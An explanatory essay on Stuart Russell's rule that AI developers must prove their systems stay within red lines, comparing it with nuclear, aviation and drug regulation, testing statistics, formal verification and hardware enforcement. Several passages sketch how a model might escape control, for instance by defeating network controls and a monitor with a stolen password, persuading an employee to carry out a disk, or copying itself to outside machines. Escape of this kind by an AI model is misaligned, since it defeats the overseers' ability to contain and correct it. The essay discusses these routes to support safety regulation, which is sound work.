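The experts in London feared that nobody could verify whether AI systems stay within red lines. Russell would make verification the developer's job. A company that couldn't show a regulator that its system would stay within the lines couldn't release it, even if the regulator had found nothing wrong. In his 2023 testimony, Russell said "so be it" if a provider could not comply.

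The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a system will stay within the limits. If neither the company nor the regulator can tell whether a model will copy itself, the EU's AI Act, which lets officials withdraw a dangerous model, allows it to stay on sale until somebody finds evidence against it, whereas Russell's rule keeps it off the market until somebody finds evidence that it won't. Because language models are opaque, nobody can answer most questions about what they will never do.

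### What nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines have to show

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident with a fault tree. They start from the accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the accident needs two failures at once, they multiply the probabilities, and if either failure is enough, they add them. In an example from Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Safety*, two parts each have a 1% chance of failing, so the chance of an accident is 0.01% if both have to fail and about 2% if either is enough. The American goal is less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, and engineers estimate that the plants do about ten times better.

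Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, and a regulator can question that. At Fukushima in 2011, one earthquake cut the power station off from the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded most of its backup generators. Five of the world's commercial reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is a higher rate than calculated, although the record includes older designs.

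Aircraft makers begin by looking for situations where the plane could do harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they must then make some failures so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type, and ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear & Aerospace PRA* puts the limit at a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour for each of about 100 catastrophic failures.

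The Boeing 737 Max shows why the assumptions matter. The software that pushed its nose down relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within a few seconds. A regulator who knew this could have challenged both the design and the assumption without flying the plane.

With medicines, the evidence comes mainly from trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration agrees a testing protocol with the company, which must then show at a series of approval gates that the drug works and is safe. The agency can demand the trial results and patient data, and can question whether the trial patients resemble those who will later take the drug.

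A company could also draw a fault tree for a red line, such as a rule that a model must not copy itself onto an outside computer. To break the rule, the model would have to try, get past the network controls and avoid detection by a monitor. Engineers know how often a valve sticks because they have records of thousands of valves. Nobody has such records of how often a model tries to escape, so a cautious analyst would assume that it always tries. If the controls and the monitor each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance of escape is one in a million a year. But a capable model might defeat both at once, for example with a stolen administrator's password. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 a year, the total risk is about 100 times higher.

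The fault tree would still be worth drawing, because it tells the regulator to ask about the password.

### One chance in 100 million

A regulator also needs to know how rare a violation has to be. Russell's best-known figure is for human extinction. In testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted by PC Gamer, he said that the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", which he compared with the background risk from asteroids. Stellar Moments reports the same figure, qualified by "perhaps", from his January 2026 session.

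Russell explained his reasoning in a newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He started from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he put at one in ten million a year, and argued that the limit for extinction had to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. So the number is his own judgement of what people would tolerate, not one taken from a study or a legal standard.

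The nuclear comparison is weak, because the American goal for core damage is 1,000 times looser than the one he assumed. The asteroid comparison is better, because an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. The figure is also less extreme than it sounds. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year, not counting people who would have been born later.

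Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That matches his range if the present risk is about one in 1,000 a year. Whitworth lists estimates from company leaders of 10% to 25%, but these are not yearly figures. A 10% risk comes to about one in 1,000 a year if spread over a century, but about one in 100 if spread over a decade, which would make the gap ten times wider. All of these estimates are guesses, and Russell said in his testimony that he didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu had got a figure of 25%.

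To turn a tolerance for extinction into a limit on crossing a red line, regulators would need to know how likely a crossing is to cause extinction. Suppose that one unauthorised self-copying in 10,000 would end in extinction. Then limiting the chance of self-copying to one in 10,000 a year would keep the resulting risk of extinction to one in 100 million a year. Nobody knows the real probability that self-copying would lead to extinction, so regulators would have to choose a limit for each red line by judgement. According to Stellar Moments, Russell thinks a system that impersonates a human once a month might be acceptable.

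### How much testing would be enough?

Testing is the method companies use now, and statistics sets a limit on what it can show. Suppose a system crosses a line with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Suppose a system has a small probability p of violating a limit in each of n independent trials. If np is 3, the chance of seeing no violations is about 5%. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For example, if 3,000 patients in a drug trial all avoid liver failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that a rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials if there are no violations, and about 470 million if there is one.

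If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, we can be 95% confident only that it fails no more than about three times per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, suggests that such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.

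A large company could afford 300 million short automated tests, which would cost $3 million at one cent each. But at a rate of one violation per 100 million conversations, a service that handled 100 billion conversations a year would still violate the limits about 1,000 times a year. To show that the chance of even one violation in a year is as low as one in 100 million, the company would need about 30 billion billion tests without a violation.

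The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a company writes 10,000 scenarios and generates 30,000 variations of each, it has 300 million tests, but a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. In the worst case the tests count as only 10,000 trials, which gives a limit of three in 10,000. Attackers distort the statistics more, because they choose the inputs, as KataGo's opponents did, instead of drawing them at random. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

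Aircraft makers couldn't meet their standard by testing either. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one plane. According to Stellar Moments, Russell said that engines must run continuously for 80,000 hours to be certified, but that is more than nine years, and the standard American endurance test takes 150 hours. Engineers can rely on a short test because they also know how the metal wears, how the parts fail and how the backups work, whereas AI developers have test results but no comparable knowledge of their systems.

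### Arguments that a regulator can check

The World Economic Forum paper uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument combines different kinds of evidence. To support the claim that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, a company might say that it removed the relevant papers from the training data, that a filter blocks dangerous answers, and that expert testers failed to get useful help. A regulator can then ask whether the same information remains in textbooks, or how long the experts tried.

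Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. Years of good play by the Go program KataGo were misleading in the same way.

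Because the case has to cover only a "given environment", a convincing one is also much easier to write for a narrow product, such as an assistant that only answers questions about train times, than for ChatGPT.

The World Economic Forum paper calls formal proof the gold standard for software. A proof covers every possible run of a program, including those nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work into three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and think strong guarantees begin at level 8. Standard tests and automated attempts to trick a model rank between 1 and 5.

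A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. Then a proof that a system stays safe for a million steps gives only about 37% confidence that it will do so in reality, because (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 is about 0.37. The computer itself can also depart from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

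The usual objection is that the world is too complicated to model. The researchers reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. They add that if an AI could carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models must be possible. That is true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could check it.

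Modelling people is especially hard. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate, readable model of human behaviour would nearly amount to AGI. They suggest instead listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works well for a factory robot, because engineers can prove that the arm will always stop in time if a worker can't move faster than three metres a second. It works badly for a chatbot, because a person who reads a reply might do almost anything, so no reply would count as safe.

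### Can anyone define harm?

Critics doubt that regulators could define the forbidden acts precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a formal definition would also need a formal account of causation. Requiring that a model never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid some of these disputes, but the verifier would need a way to read the model's beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm, such as the number of users who complain, may stop tracking harm once a powerful system works to reduce that number.

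Self-replication is easier to define, but a formal definition still has to specify whether a compressed copy or a smaller model trained on the first one's answers counts. Engineers can sometimes avoid the question by proving something stricter than the rule requires. Suppose a model's parameters take up a terabyte, and the only cable out of the building can carry no more than a gigabyte a day. Sending out a full copy would take at least 1,000 days, however the model behaved. A regulator could check the cable without deciding what "autonomously" means.

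The cable would not stop a model from persuading an employee to carry a disk out, and no cable would stop a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen. Proofs of this kind suit acts that must pass through a physical bottleneck. Nobody has a comparable specification for acts that consist only of words.

### Designs that might pass

Russell told Whitworth that he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who see no way to build a safe superintelligent system. He thinks a path exists but calls it long, narrow and difficult, and says the industry isn't following it. He also gave the AI bubble a 75% chance of bursting and hoped that a burst would give researchers a decade to change direction, but a year later that respite hasn't come.

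One of Russell's candidates is what he calls well-founded AI, which engineers assemble from parts they understand. In his July 2024 talk, he gave probabilistic programming as an example. The programmer writes down explicit assumptions, such as how common each disease is and which symptoms it causes, and the program calculates what follows from a particular patient's symptoms. A doctor can read the assumptions and correct them. But writing them down for everything a chatbot can discuss is an enormous task. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write such programs for people to check. KataGo's search was understandable but failed because it relied on an opaque network, and careless use of language models here could lead to a similar failure.

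Another candidate is the formal oracle, a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical argument. A simple checker rejects any invalid step, so the oracle can state a falsehood only if it follows from what people told it. Russell thinks such oracles would be fairly easy to prove safe and still very valuable, and he offers them as a third option if the world ever has to choose between shutting down AI and "driving off the cliff".

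The oracle's limits come from its inputs and its users. If chemists give it a wrong theory of how a drug binds to a protein, it will derive wrong conclusions by valid logic. Even with a correct theory, somebody could use its conclusions to design a poison. Russell's examples of what oracles could provide, safer cars and better medicine, would both need a good world model as well as valid logic.

The programme of Dalrymple and colleagues allows any kind of AI, including a language model, if the verifier can check what it produces. One of their examples is translating software from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many security flaws. An opaque model writes the new program, and a verifier has to prove that it does the same thing as the old one. If the proof fails, nobody uses the translation. People don't need to understand the proof, because the program that checks it may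 be only a few hundred lines long. They also propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

The paper predicted that AI would do much of the work of writing proofs, and the hundreds of mathematical results that Paul Christiano cited in 2026 suggest that this was right. Such help is most useful where the specification is already clear, as with software, because a better theorem prover does not supply a definition of something like manipulation.

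### How far assistance games have come

The human-compatible AI researchers' own alternative is the assistance game, and its most advanced published solver is the house-building assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of each house. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built almost nothing because its wrong guesses about the hidden blueprint taught it not to act. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from placing blocks first.

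Participants liked how the final assistant learned from corrections. When a participant removed a wrong block, the assistant often removed others like it. But the study had 16 participants and used a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The solver also needs a model of how people behave, which the researchers built from 18 recorded sessions with five players. An assistant for office work would need a model of people who change their minds, leave things out and don't have a blueprint.

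In November 2026, according to Daily Baltic, Russell proposed that a system that lacks information should put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's. But Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched a version for language models, and building a house in Minecraft is still very far from a finished product.

A finished product wouldn't automatically satisfy Russell's rule either. The theorems about deference apply to a machine that solves the assistance game properly, but the Minecraft assistant approximates a solution with a neural network trained on examples. That network is as opaque as KataGo's. Its developers would still have to show that the approximation is good enough in situations they hadn't tested.

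### Detectors, off switches and chips

Proofs can rest on wrong assumptions, so Russell also wants a backup. In his 2024 talk he proposed a violation detector that nobody can remove, to go with the off switch he had asked the Senate for. He wants the limits to be clear enough for software to detect violations.

A shutdown switch can't be used until the problem is detected. OpenAI can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip for 81 days. An escaped copy is harder to stop because it may be running on somebody else's machine. According to Daily Baltic, Russell thinks a universal shutdown mechanism would be difficult but necessary. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model couldn't decipher, disable or erase by copying itself.

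None of this would stop people who don't intend to obey the law. Anyone can copy software for free and publish it anonymously, so Russell wants to enforce the rule through computer chips, which only a few companies can make, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He told Whitworth that his best bet, though challenging, is chips that check whether software is safe to run.

In the simplest version, a chip would run only software with a digital signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers check signatures now. Russell prefers proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. A program comes with a proof that it obeys a published policy, for example that it never reads memory belonging to another program. The computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks each step. Finding the proof may be hard, but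 checking it is quick, as with a completed sudoku. If somebody tampers with the program, the computer refuses to run it unless the proof is still valid, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy.

Russell describes a switch from machines that run anything unless it is known to be malicious to machines that run nothing unless it is known to be safe, so the computer doesn't have to trust whoever sent the software. To speed up the change, software companies could release new versions that run only on the new machines. Stellar Moments reports that he has consulted hardware architects and security experts, and that they were "reasonably optimistic".

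Hardware can block programs that lack a safety proof, but it can't produce the proof. Researchers know how to prove that a language model's program stays within its own memory, but proving that it will never advise a terrorist requires a specification and a world model that nobody has. A chip also can't detect such advice from the operations it runs, because chatbots and weather forecasts both run as long series of matrix multiplications.

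Existing chips would also still run any program, including downloaded models that no company could withdraw. A student would need a proof for a ten-line program, or an exemption that other people could abuse. Russell stresses that checking proofs, unlike checking signatures, needs no central authority. But somebody would still have to choose the policy that the chips enforce, and whoever could change it would control what the world's new computers may run.

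### A ban on today's models?

Companies say that they can't comply with any rule of this kind and that it would therefore effectively ban their products. Russell accepts that result, for the reason he gave in his story about the giant birds.

The effect would vary from line to line. A company that keeps a model on its own machines could make a reasonable case that the model won't copy itself, based on limits like the cable. It would struggle to make a strong case about weapons advice, and it couldn't make one about defamation. A law that included all three lines would therefore remove every general-purpose chatbot from sale, along with much of the useful work they do. A legislature that didn't want that could begin with the lines for which evidence is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict than Russell, because they would demand such guarantees only above some threshold of risk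 or capability.

The rule also applies only at release. The Philadelphia tip came from a test, and the model that gained internet access in September 2026 was a research model. A company that did not sell its best system could keep using it internally without proving that it stays within the limits.

Competition between companies and between countries is another difficulty. According to Whitworth, the head of one large AI company told Russell that no company can leave the race and that only a government could stop it. The executive thought that would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which he called "the best we can hope for". A national rule could apply equally to domestic and foreign products, so it need not disadvantage a country's companies at home. It would not bind foreign armies or laboratories, and a country that makes its own chips could leave out the checks.

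### What OpenAI proposed in November 2026

OpenAI has adopted some of this rule's terms. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before its staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. The reviews cover internal use, which Russell's rule does not. But no law requires a safety case, and OpenAI can decide what evidence is good enough. California's SB 53 could hold the company only to what its published safety plan promises.

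On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

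| | Russell's rule | OpenAI's safety cases | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Release | Staff use and release | Passing a set level of ability |
| What the developer has to show | The system will not cross red lines | An evidence-based argument for safety | Adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | A regulator | OpenAI | The laboratories, by agreement |

Altman and Brockman accept Russell's main principle, that a developer who can't show safety should not go ahead. Their limits would also apply to models that a company never sells. But they don't specify the standard of proof, so a laboratory could count good test results as adequate safeguards. Russell wants an argument that also covers untested inputs. An agreement among competitors also gives none of them the power to stop another that breaks it.

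They would measure ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining reduces a model's average loss per word, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and anyone with access to the model can calculate its perplexity with little computation.

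Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* he argued that perplexity misses much of models' capability and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That would be bad if Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter are right that imitation is the safer part of training. A laboratory could stay within the limit on prediction while rewards for success made its model a more persistent hacker.
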